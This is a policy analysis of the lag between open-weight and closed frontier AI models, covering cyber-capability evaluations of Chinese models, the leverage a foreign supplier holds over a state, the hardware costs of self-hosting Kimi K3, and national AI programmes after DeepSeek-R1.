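| Measurement | Published | What it covers | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, 2023–2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| 17-benchmark comparison | Mid-2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
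| 17-benchmark comparison | Mid-2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Dborin | June 2026 | 18 benchmarks, averaged | Just under 5 months |
| Lyptus Research | 2026 | Offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber, open models of January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
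| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

All of these figures cover capability levels that open models have already reached, so they cannot show how long today's best closed models will stay ahead.

### Tuning to public tests

Once a benchmark's questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can keep adjusting a model until its score improves. Both raise the score more than the model's usefulness. Epoch AI warns that open-weight developers seem to do more of this than closed ones, so its four-month estimate of the lag is probably too low.

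The 17-benchmark comparison supports the warning. It set score thresholds on each test, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open model doing so. The two ranges in the table come from about 110 of these gaps, and the lag on private tests was almost twice as long as on public ones. On both sets of tests, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and grew afterwards.

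Some of the difference may have other causes. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open models through third-party hosts, where faulty set-ups can lower the scores. Closed developers have also had access to parts of some "private" tests, as OpenAI did with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, which could make their models look better than they are. And all the reasoning benchmarks in the comparison were private, so the effect of secrecy is hard to separate from the effect of the subject tested. The true lag may therefore be somewhat shorter than eight to ten months, but it is almost certainly longer than the lag measured on public tests alone.

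### AISI's cyber tests

An advantage of AISI's study is that one organisation ran all the models. It used two kinds of test. One kind was the narrow task, which tests a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. AISI used 70 narrow tasks: 18 suited to a technically minded novice, 25 to an apprentice, 19 to a practitioner and eight to an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

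GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also almost seven months older than V4-Pro and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

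The lag was longer when the model had to carry out a long task. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few cyber ranges and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, one full attempt at the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For some uses, a buyer could spend part of the saving on more attempts, but these don't help if the model always stalls at the same step.

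The lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7, but the gap in capability may not have shrunk. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. At the midpoints of the two ranges, an eight-month lag at the earlier pace and a 5.5-month lag at the later one, open models could complete tasks about half as long as frontier models could (factors of 2.0 and 2.3). If the faster pace had applied all along, the gap did narrow, from a factor of more than 3 to 2.3. The Lyptus figures also give a factor of 2, since its lag and its doubling time since 2024 are both 5.7 months.

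### The joint test of Kimi K3

AISI's lag study left out Kimi K3, whose weights were not yet public. On 23 July, four days before the weights became public, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One part of the study used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known weaknesses in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, according to The Decoder. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an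 attacker run any program on the target. The leading models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 weaknesses.

The other part was The Last Ones:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average step reached, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full attacks completed, of 10 | – | 1 | 6 and 7 (the two best) |

How far K3 trails the frontier depends on the measure. K3 completed the simulated network attack once, and Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 had done so in two of ten attempts in the spring, but these are too few attempts to show which model is more reliable. Judged by the first complete attack, K3 was less than three months behind GPT-5.5. Judged by average progress, it was far behind the best models of July. The first measure matters to an attacker who can try many times, and the second to one who gets a single chance before the alarm goes off, though the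 simulated network had no alarms or defenders.

The two institutes called the results preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and its overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure full ability, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The gap in what an ordinary customer could get from the models was therefore smaller than the gap in scores.

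### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Within a month, another Chinese model appeared to surpass K3's cyber scores. Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August and reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a public test of finding bugs. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. Those results would be expected if Zhipu had tuned the model to CyberGym or concentrated on finding bugs.

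*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Zhipu's competitor Anthropic, compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself, and the paper found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at this. Anthropic has an interest in presenting Chinese open models as dangerous, but CAISI had judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its own assessment of 17 September.

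April to August is about four months, but Barry's cyber index puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The two figures may be compatible, because Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the index result in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October and counted back from that day. Six to seven months earlier is roughly when Mythos Preview appeared. Two months of the lag would then be time in which no open developer released anything better.

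Kimi K3.1 Pro is a version of K3 trained further, with substantially more reinforcement learning (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). On Raschka's general measure, it has the shortest lag of any recent open model. But Moonshot removed cyber-related data from its training, saying that it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Some of the model's lag in hacking is therefore deliberate, and it is little evidence of what Moonshot could build. Another developer could choose differently, as Zhipu apparently did.

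### Models that outsiders cannot test

Companies train and test a model for some time before they sell it, and sometimes they never sell it. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public benchmark results, and it notes that leading closed developers hold back some of their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the scores in his chart earlier with private models.

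If a company has a model h months before releasing it, and an open model matches it L months after the release, then the open model trails the frontier by L + h months. For example, if Anthropic had Claude Fable 5.1 for two months before its release, K3.1 Pro's lag would be about four months instead of 64 days. The published figures therefore all understate how far open models trail the most capable models in existence. Nobody can correct them properly, because no outsider knows h and it varies from model to model.

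Mythos Preview falls between a public release and a model kept internal. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. A comparison limited to models on general sale would measure the open-weight lag from the date another model reached the same level and went on sale.

Open developers also hold models back. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for 11 days before publishing the weights, and must have had the model for longer. Moonshot's delay and Anthropic's partly cancel in a comparison of the two companies' abilities, but not for a government that can only download models. The public lag is the right measure for that government if it is choosing between products, since nobody can buy an unreleased model. But the government will be misled if it uses the public lag to judge what the most powerful systems can already do, because that lag leaves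 out the time frontier developers hold models before release.

### What the evidence supports by type of task

A lag of three to six months is well supported for routine office work and programming tasks of a few hours, since several independent measurements on different scales fall in that range. The lag also matters least for these tasks. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, concludes that both open and closed models can do tasks of under eight hours. That conclusion is probably too generous for unfamiliar problems, but plausible for work that resembles the public benchmarks.

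The estimated lag is longer for hard reasoning on unfamiliar problems, perhaps eight months, and is subject to the uncertainty about private tests described above. An earlier CAISI test also supports a longer estimate. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, was only a modest improvement over DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in mathematical reasoning and cyber.

In cyber, open-weight models trail the frontier by longer when they have to carry out more of the attack by themselves. A reasonable estimate of the lag is four to five months for separate skills and six to seven months for whole operations. It varies widely between models because developers now choose how much cyber ability to train in or leave out. Models also seem to become reliable at a task only some time after they first succeed at it.

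None of this can be assumed to hold for biology or other dangerous fields. AISI says its cyber results support no inference about other capabilities, and K3.1 Pro shows that a model's skill in one area can differ greatly from its skill in others.

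## What a state gains by running models it did not build

A lag of a few months matters little if a technology takes decades to spread through an economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers have overtaken their rivals by putting new general-purpose technologies to use across their economies faster than those rivals did, regardless of who invented them.

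### Ding's diffusion theory

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has uses in most industries, keeps improving for a long time and makes other inventions more valuable. Firms need years to reorganise their work around it, and they need many ordinary engineers, not just a few brilliant inventors, to adapt it to each trade. Countries whose schools and training systems produce more of these engineers (Ding calls this "skill infrastructure") spread the technology sooner. Their productivity then rises across the economy, which makes them more powerful. In the older "leading sector" theory, power goes instead to whichever country dominates the newest fast-growing industry.

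Ding compares Germany and the United States in the late nineteenth century to show the difference between inventing a technology and spreading its use. German scientists made the celebrated breakthroughs in chemistry, and the leading-sector theory treats Germany's chemical industry as the model of how a country rises. But the United States was the country that overtook Britain, and its firms had spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through manufacturing and applied basic chemical processes in many industries.

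The case is encouraging for a country that uses other people's inventions, but Ding studied states that were already among the six most powerful. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a debate with Ding about his theory, David Kang objects that Japan was never likely to overtake the United States in the 1990s, however well it used computers, because its population was too small. Ding replies that Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's. Few middle powers today could come close to that share. They could become richer by the route Ding describes without gaining power over other states.

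The main objection to applying the theory to AI comes from Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and can copy itself. Ding's mechanism depends on engineers being scarce. If AI can do their work, a country with access to the best model can buy in a few years the skills that others took a generation to train. If diffusion takes three years instead of thirty, a six-month lag grows from less than 2% of the period to about 17%. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, considers the extreme case of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. It argues that access to frontier AI would be the most effective way for middle powers to keep their economic and military weight through such a period.

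Ding did not address this question in the published reply. The objection is probably right about software but weaker elsewhere. An AI system can write the code that connects it to a hospital's records, but it cannot decide who is liable for a wrong diagnosis. Even Leicht and Ball, who want middle powers to use frontier AI, describe adapting governments and economies to it as a generational effort.

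### What a supplier can extract

If a state relies on a foreign model, the supplier can threaten to cut off access. That threat is only as strong as the frontier premium, which is how much more the best model is worth to the user than the best open or cheap alternative.

Let V be the yearly value of the best closed model to a country, before paying for it, and s the share of that value that an open-weight model would provide. P is the price of the closed service and c the cost of running the open one. The most that the supplier or its government can demand on top of the price is

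**X = (1 − s)V − (P − c)**

If the demand exceeds that amount, the country does better by switching. The demand could be for money, or for a concession on trade or export licences that the country values at the same amount.

Suppose the closed model is worth $10 billion a year and either option costs $1 billion to use:

| Value the open model provides | Loss from switching | Most the supplier can demand |
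| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 40% | $6 billion | $6 billion |

If the closed service cost $2 billion, each limit would fall by $1 billion, because the supplier's price would already include part of the premium.

Suppliers will usually get less than the limit, because a company that cuts off a customer loses the revenue and a competitor can offer better terms. A government can remove that competition by restricting all its companies at once, which is why Washington's threats matter more than any single company's. The customer may also have something to withhold. Brookings lists the lithography systems, memory chips and wafers that American technology companies buy from Europe, Japan and South Korea, though it advises against using them to apply pressure. Leicht's fallback advice to middle powers, in Reed's summary, is to ask what will stay scarce if intelligence becomes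 abundant. He thinks the United States would still hold more leverage and would have a reason to rebuild those industries at home.

The formula also assumes that the country can switch at once. If it needs three months to set up the open model and has no model in the meantime, it loses $2.5 billion. The open model then provides 80% of the value, so the country loses another $1.5 billion over the rest of the year. The $4 billion total is twice the limit in the table. In June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A ministry already running an open-weight model would have lost only the premium. Brookings therefore suggests maintaining open-weight models as a fallback.

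Nobody has measured s for a whole country, but test scores give a rough idea of how it varies. The first four rows below come from the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, and the last comes from the joint British and American cyber test of July.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed result | K3's score as a share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spreadsheet work (SpreadsheetBench 2) | 34.8 | 34.7 | 100% |
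| Questions on office documents (OfficeQA Pro) | 63.3 | 69.9 | 91% |
| Legal research (Legal Research Bench) | 44.2 | 49.5 | 89% |
| Research-level physics (CritPt) | 23.4 | 32.3 | 72% |
| Attacks on a browser engine (ExploitBench) | 32.2 | 76.2 (average of leading US models) | 42% |

Moonshot chose the tests on its model card and ran some of them itself, and open-weight models tend to do better on public tests than on private ones. A model's value also isn't proportional to its score. A legal assistant that makes a few more mistakes than a better one may be worth far less than 89% as much if a lawyer has to check every line. In a contest with an attacker, the weaker model may be worth almost nothing.

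A country's average across all uses can therefore mislead it. Suppose $9 billion of the $10 billion comes from routine work, where the open model provides 95% of the value, and $1 billion from cyber defence, where it provides none. The open model is then worth 85.5% of the closed one, and the closed model's supplier can demand at most $1.45 billion. More than two-thirds of that comes from cyber defence. Such a country should secure frontier access for its cyber agency and can use open models almost everywhere else. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies, including a similar one that it calls hedging, which means using AI from several countries.

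### Whether deployment brings control over standards

Limiting what a supplier can demand protects a state. The larger claim is that states that use AI widely will also set the terms for those who build it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) gives the most concrete version of this claim. It proposes that governments agree on shared benchmarks for AI in medicine, finance and other sectors, then buy together from suppliers that meet them. So far, adopting AI has given states control over their own systems but little over anyone else's.

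Procurement has the most potential. According to Brookings, public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year, or 13.6% of EU GDP, on goods, services and works. Only a small part of that is spent on AI. The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, of June 2026, would have public bodies consider criteria other than price when they buy cloud and AI systems, but Brookings doubts that the draft would change many purchases. It proposes that governments commit a fixed share of their spending in areas such as telecommunications and defence, and that European, Japanese and South Korean suppliers be free to bid in one another's markets. Binding launch orders of this kind helped Airbus grow. The Tony Blair Institute warns that quotas for open-source purchases tend not to work, so a binding rule would probably have to specify what a system must do without requiring a particular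 licence.

Adopting states have done more with language data. AI Singapore's SEA-LION project built one of the largest multilingual datasets for South-East Asian languages, and Ukraine is fine-tuning a national model on Google's open-weight Gemma. In a foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's paper, Ukraine's acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, describes sovereignty as "owning the adaptation layer". Fine-tuning gives Ukraine real control over how the model handles Ukrainian, but Google decides what the next Gemma will be.

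Public data sometimes influences what a frontier developer builds. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, an international public archive. Britain's OpenBind consortium plans a dataset of more than 500,000 structures of proteins bound to drug-like molecules, about 20 times as many as researchers produced in the past 50 years. But a state could gain this influence without deploying any open-weight models, because it comes from producing data that developers want.

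Existing regulators set the rules for their sectors and can decide what a hospital or bank may use. Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. A big market can have that effect whether its hospitals run Qwen or Claude, but a small market may not.

The best example of a middle power shaping technical standards is scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library that came out of French public research. It standardised how programmers train and test small models, and users now download it about 150 million times a month. France got that influence by building a tool and paying for its upkeep. Anthropic, an American frontier developer, created the Model Context Protocol, a newer standard for connecting AI models to other software. European governments and companies tried to set standards for a shared cloud through Gaia-X, but the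 project had little capital and no product of its own. Brookings notes that years of standards work never produced a competitor to the big American cloud companies.

Adopting a foreign model can also bring in other countries' standards. A model often comes with the cloud service, software and chips that its supplier prefers. Huawei, for example, has marketed DeepSeek as part of its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. The Tony Blair Institute calls this vertical lock-in and treats it as a reason to build skills that apply to any model.

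A buyers' coalition might also meet resistance from Washington. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains whose members include Japan, South Korea and the EU. Under the draft, countries could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Its immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but Brookings points out that the wording could also cover an independent effort by middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

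### The hardware for a free model

A model has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits, or half a byte, each, they take up

**2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes**

The Nvidia H200, a widely used AI accelerator, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 1,400 gigabytes of weights would need at least ten accelerators. The actual files are 1.56 terabytes, because the 4-bit format also stores scaling factors and some parts of the model use more bits. That raises the minimum to 12. Since these accelerators usually come in servers of eight, a buyer needs two servers, or 16 accelerators.

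K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, which reduces the arithmetic. But the next token may need different ones, so the whole model has to stay in memory.

Soon after Moonshot AI released the weights of *Kimi-K3*, one user ran the model on 16 H200 accelerators and posted the measurements on its Hugging Face page. The weights took up 103 gigabytes on each accelerator. After other overheads, just under 8 gigabytes per accelerator remained for conversations in progress, enough for about 309,000 tokens across all users. K3 can in principle handle a million tokens in one conversation, so this installation could not have held a single conversation of that length.

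With 54 requests running at once, the system produced 147 tokens a second, or 12.7 million a day. If an answer and its reasoning take 2,000 tokens, the system could produce about 6,300 answers a day, enough for a department but not for a national civil service.

Moonshot's own service charges $15 per million tokens of output, according to Thunder Compute, a company that rents out AI chips. Buying the day's output from Moonshot would cost about $190. Renting 16 accelerators at $2 an hour each, the price DeepSeek assumed for its older chips, would cost $768 a day. To match Moonshot's price on output alone, the system would have to produce about 590 tokens a second, four times what the user measured.

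This comparison makes self-hosting look worse than it is. It leaves out Moonshot's charge of $3 per million input tokens, which can add up with long documents. The system's speed was still rising at 54 requests, and newer chips handle the 4-bit format directly, which the H200 cannot. A bigger, well-run installation would be much cheaper per answer. Yotta Labs (2026), another cloud vendor, cites a recommendation of 64 or more accelerators for serving K3. A government therefore needs heavy, steady use to save money by running the largest open models itself. With less use, it would be paying extra for privacy and control. Smaller models such as Kimi K2.6 run on a single server, but they provide less of the value of a frontier model.

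### Chips, cloud and staff

A state that runs an open-weight model does not depend on the model's developer, but it still depends on whoever supplies the hardware. According to Thunder Compute, K3 runs at full speed on Nvidia's B200 and B300 and AMD's MI350X, and Nvidia and AMD are both American. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia accelerators and so remains exposed to US jurisdiction.

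A state that depends on imported accelerators has more time to respond to a cutoff than one that depends on a closed model. A supplier can switch off an API in an afternoon, but accelerators that a state already owns keep working until they wear out. If Washington refuses to license the next shipment, the state still has some years to find alternatives. Brookings suggests stockpiling accelerators, supporting chipmakers such as Japan's Rapidus and designing domestic chips for inference. A state that runs its open model on an American cloud gets little of this extra time, because the host can suspend its account.

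Leicht and Ball expect AI to shift income from the countries that use it to those that build it. Users of an open-weight model pay its developer little or nothing, but if they rent foreign servers to run it, most of the money they spend still leaves the country.

The K3 test also shows why skilled staff matter. The user first tried vLLM, one of the main programs for serving open models, but a bug made it load about 130 gigabytes onto each accelerator whether the user spread the model over 16 or 32. A second program, SGLang, worked after the user changed a network setting and moved some temporary files off a shared disk. These problems are ordinary for a specialist, but a ministry without one would have been stuck. The Tony Blair Institute acknowledges that many departments lack people who can evaluate, fine-tune and maintain a model, and that an off-the-shelf service is cheaper for some general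 uses.

### Measured gains

There is little direct evidence of what states have gained from running open-weight models. The Tony Blair Institute cites an estimate that the average country's GDP would be 2.2% lower in the long run if no country contributed to open-source software, and another that such software was worth £46.5 billion to British business in 2020. Both estimates are for ordinary software, which runs on cheap computers and which programmers can inspect line by line. The institute also reports that 63% of companies use an open AI model, but this figure doesn't show whether those companies became more productive or would have done worse with a closed model.

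The best-documented government case is Redbox, a tool that the British government's AI incubator built for complex document analysis and released as open source. Most civil servants who used it only wanted secure access to an ordinary language model, and the incubator retired it as commercial tools improved. The institute concludes that in-house tools need constant checking against what users want. The case also suggests that a state able to build its own AI tools may still find that it makes more sense to buy them.

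AISI's cyber test comes closest to measuring the savings. In it, GLM-5.2 was much cheaper per attempt than Claude Opus 4.6 but got less far. Those costs were list prices, so they don't show what a government would pay if it ran the model itself.

If Ding is right about how long diffusion takes, weak evidence of gains in 2026 is unsurprising. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the gains from computers appeared in those statistics in the 1990s. A delay like this makes it hard for a government to tell early on whether its AI programme is failing or just needs more time.

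## What governments changed after DeepSeek's January 2025 release

South Korea, India, France and the European Union announced new AI programmes within a month of DeepSeek-R1's release. Much of what they announced was already under way. DeepSeek's influence is easiest to see in South Korea, where the government started a contest to build a national model, disqualified one of the best-known entrants for reusing open components, and planned a much larger programme before the contest ended.

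| Date | Event | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2024 | Japan starts GENIAC, which subsidises computing for model developers | – |
| March 2024 | India approves the IndiaAI Mission | ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) |
| April 2024 | Canada budgets for AI computing | C$2 billion |
| December 2024 | The EU picks its first seven AI Factories (computing centres for AI developers) | €1.5 billion |
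| 13 January 2025 | The UK publishes its AI Opportunities Action Plan | – |
| **20 January 2025** | **DeepSeek releases R1** | |
| 30 January 2025 | India invites proposals for national models | From the IndiaAI Mission |
| 9 February 2025 | France announces data-centre investments | €109 billion, mostly private |
| 11 February 2025 | The EU announces InvestAI | €200 billion target, public and private |
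| 20 February 2025 | South Korea announces a national model project | About 800 billion won for 10,000 accelerators |

### South Korea's model contest

Korean companies were building language models well before R1. Naver, which runs the country's main search engine, had launched HyperCLOVA X, and LG had its Exaone models. Futurium's *HyperCLOVA X* describes Naver's model as a way to protect Korea's AI sovereignty. The government was planning a national AI computing centre but had no joint model project.

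On 4 February 2025, South Korea's Democratic Party held an emergency meeting at the National Assembly on the "DeepSeek shock". Politicians and companies were calling for a supplementary budget to buy tens of thousands of accelerators, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Up to 5 Trillion Won Sought*. The acting president, Choi Sang-mok, presented a national plan on 20 February and called DeepSeek both a risk and an opportunity for a latecomer like Korea, Bernama reported. The state would choose a team of companies to build a world-class model and support the team with accelerators, data and money for salaries. A ministry official said companies working separately were taking too long, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Selecting a 'National Representative AI Team' to Develop World-Class AI Models*.

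DeepSeek explains South Korea's model project better than its hardware purchases. The Korea Times (2025) reported that in February 2025 the government was speeding up a computing centre it already intended to build. W.Media's *South Korea aims to secure 18,000 GPUs* quotes the national AI committee, which justified the accelerators by citing America's Stargate data-centre project and France's plans. The main purchase followed a supplementary budget in May 2025. The OECD puts the purchase at 1.46 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) for 13,000 accelerators.

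The contest began in June 2025. Its target was a model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition Ignites for Sovereign AI Development* reported that 15 consortia applied. The science ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, NC AI, Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research, and planned to eliminate teams until two remained.

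### The dispute over Chinese components

The ministry wanted models that Korean teams had trained from scratch, so fine-tuned foreign models did not qualify. When the five teams presented their models in December 2025, outsiders began checking them for borrowed components. AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* described the issue as whether components from Chinese firms were compatible with "sovereign AI".

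On 15 January 2026 the ministry disqualified Naver because of its encoders. An encoder converts an image or a recording into numbers that a language model can process, and developers often take one from an existing open model. Naver had taken its vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. The encoders' licences allowed this use, but the ministry's rule was stricter. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), a team could use open-source tools but had to start with newly initialised weights and train them on data it had obtained itself. NC AI was also eliminated in this round, and LG came first with 90.2 points out of 100.

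Two other teams faced similar accusations. The head of a rival start-up alleged that Upstage had derived its model from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. Upstage responded with a public verification and the accuser apologised, Digital Today reported. Critics also questioned SK Telecom's A.X K1, which uses multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving design that DeepSeek introduced. SK Telecom trained the weights itself, and the ministry allowed teams to copy published ideas. Pre-training A.X K1 took about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 accelerators, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national projects from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. That works out at 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours, compared with 2.7 million for DeepSeek's V3 a year earlier.

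The Asia Business Daily's *Independent K-Architecture Is Not Easy* reports complaints that the ministry had not clearly defined "from scratch". The ministry replied that its guidelines had included examples and that Naver had apparently not asked beforehand. Retraining the encoder would not have made Korea's supply of it safer, because Alibaba could not have withdrawn a copy that Naver had already downloaded under a free licence. The better argument for the from-scratch rule is that a team which has trained every part can build the next version without waiting for a foreign release. Retraining also removes any hidden flaw in the borrowed weights. It is hard to say whether these benefits justify the extra computing, because Korea's teams had few accelerators to spare.

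The ministry gave a vacant place in the contest to Motif Technologies, a start-up, then eliminated the company in August 2026. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif's model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, ranking tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. But the index counted for only 25 of the contest's 100 points, and Motif did worse than the other teams on usability. Scores published in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) imply that the three surviving teams averaged about 35 on the same index. By that measure, Korea dropped its most capable model. The decision makes sense if the aim was a model that Korean firms would use, but it fits badly with the 95% target.

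Naver returned to government work in September 2026, when its consortium beat one led by SK Telecom for a contract to develop a cybersecurity model (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity*, 2026).

### Plans that were already under way

India is the other country where officials openly responded to DeepSeek. Before R1, the IndiaAI Mission was mainly buying access to accelerators. On 30 January 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, invited proposals for Indian foundation models and compared the country's stock of chips with the roughly 2,000 that DeepSeek had used. India had set the budget in 2024, so DeepSeek affected its spending priorities more than the total. By mid-2026 India had 11 projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), two Indian models,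 Sarvam and Param2, featured at the Delhi AI summit in February 2026.

The British plan came out a week before R1, so it cannot have been a response to it. It promised to increase public AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. British policy had already changed direction for domestic reasons. The Conservative government promised about £900 million for computing in March 2023, and Labour shelved the largest part, a supercomputer in Edinburgh, in August 2024. Labour restored the supercomputer in June 2025 with up to £750 million and set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies and research. CNAS counts the UK among the few places with working programmes for computing, models and data.

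Canada had also made its main decision before R1. Its November 2025 budget offered C$925.6 million over five years for public AI infrastructure, but C$800 million of that was money the government had already set aside. Canadian officials seem to have worried more about the United States than about China. Chatham House cites a November 2025 government white paper on data sovereignty and links such concerns to the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad.

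The French government spent about $44 million in 2024 on some 1,500 new AI chips for the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris, according to CNAS (2024). The €109 billion that President Macron announced in February 2025 was far larger, but it consisted mostly of private and foreign commitments to build data centres. Investors would have needed more than the three weeks between R1's release and the announcement to plan projects of that size. Macron timed the announcement for the Paris AI summit, which France had scheduled long before R1.

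The EU announced InvestAI at the same summit. Its existing AI Factories programme has since grown from seven sites to 19, according to *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank. The EU also funds OpenEuroLLM, a consortium that trains multilingual open models, and has announced a Frontier AI Initiative to develop a more capable European model. CFG notes that the EU still has 5–6% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with about 75% in the United States.

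Japan's GENIAC programme pays for accelerators that start-ups and universities can use. The country's largest spending increase came in December 2025, when the economy ministry announced a budget of ¥1.23 trillion ($7.9 billion) for AI and semiconductors, nearly four times the previous level. Of this, ¥387.3 billion was for domestic models and computing infrastructure, according to Sovereign Fields' *Global AI Sovereignty Intelligence Map* (2026), a tracker that compiles official and press reports. DeepSeek may have strengthened the case for this spending, but the announcement came eleven months after R1 and Japan was already subsidising chips, so it is a weak example of a reaction to the model.

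### Building on someone else's weights

Other governments put less emphasis on training from scratch. Singapore's regional project, SEA-LION, began in 2023 and trained its first models itself. Later versions used Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 AI Singapore released one built on Qwen. The project still aimed to make a model that handles South-East Asian languages well, but AI Singapore switched base models when a better one became available, which Korea's contest rules would not have allowed.

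The United Arab Emirates both trains its own models and builds on foreign ones. Its Technology Innovation Institute has trained the Falcon models from scratch since 2023. In September 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI and the company G42 released K2-Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen 2.5. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a consensusdrift newsletter article by one of the CNAS index's authors, points out that this came only months after the UAE and American companies had announced Stargate UAE, a huge data-centre project. The UAE was therefore combining American hardware with Chinese weights.

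In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national AI system that would run DeepSeek on chips from Huawei, another Chinese company. American officials took notice, and her office withdrew the remarks the next day. The US government had no practical way to stop Malaysians from downloading DeepSeek, but it could influence Malaysia's access to American AI chips.

Ukraine chose Gemma for its national model, which the digital ministry is developing with the mobile operator Kyivstar. The project began after R1's release but uses an American base model. Ukraine's main reasons were its language and the need to keep sensitive data under its own control.

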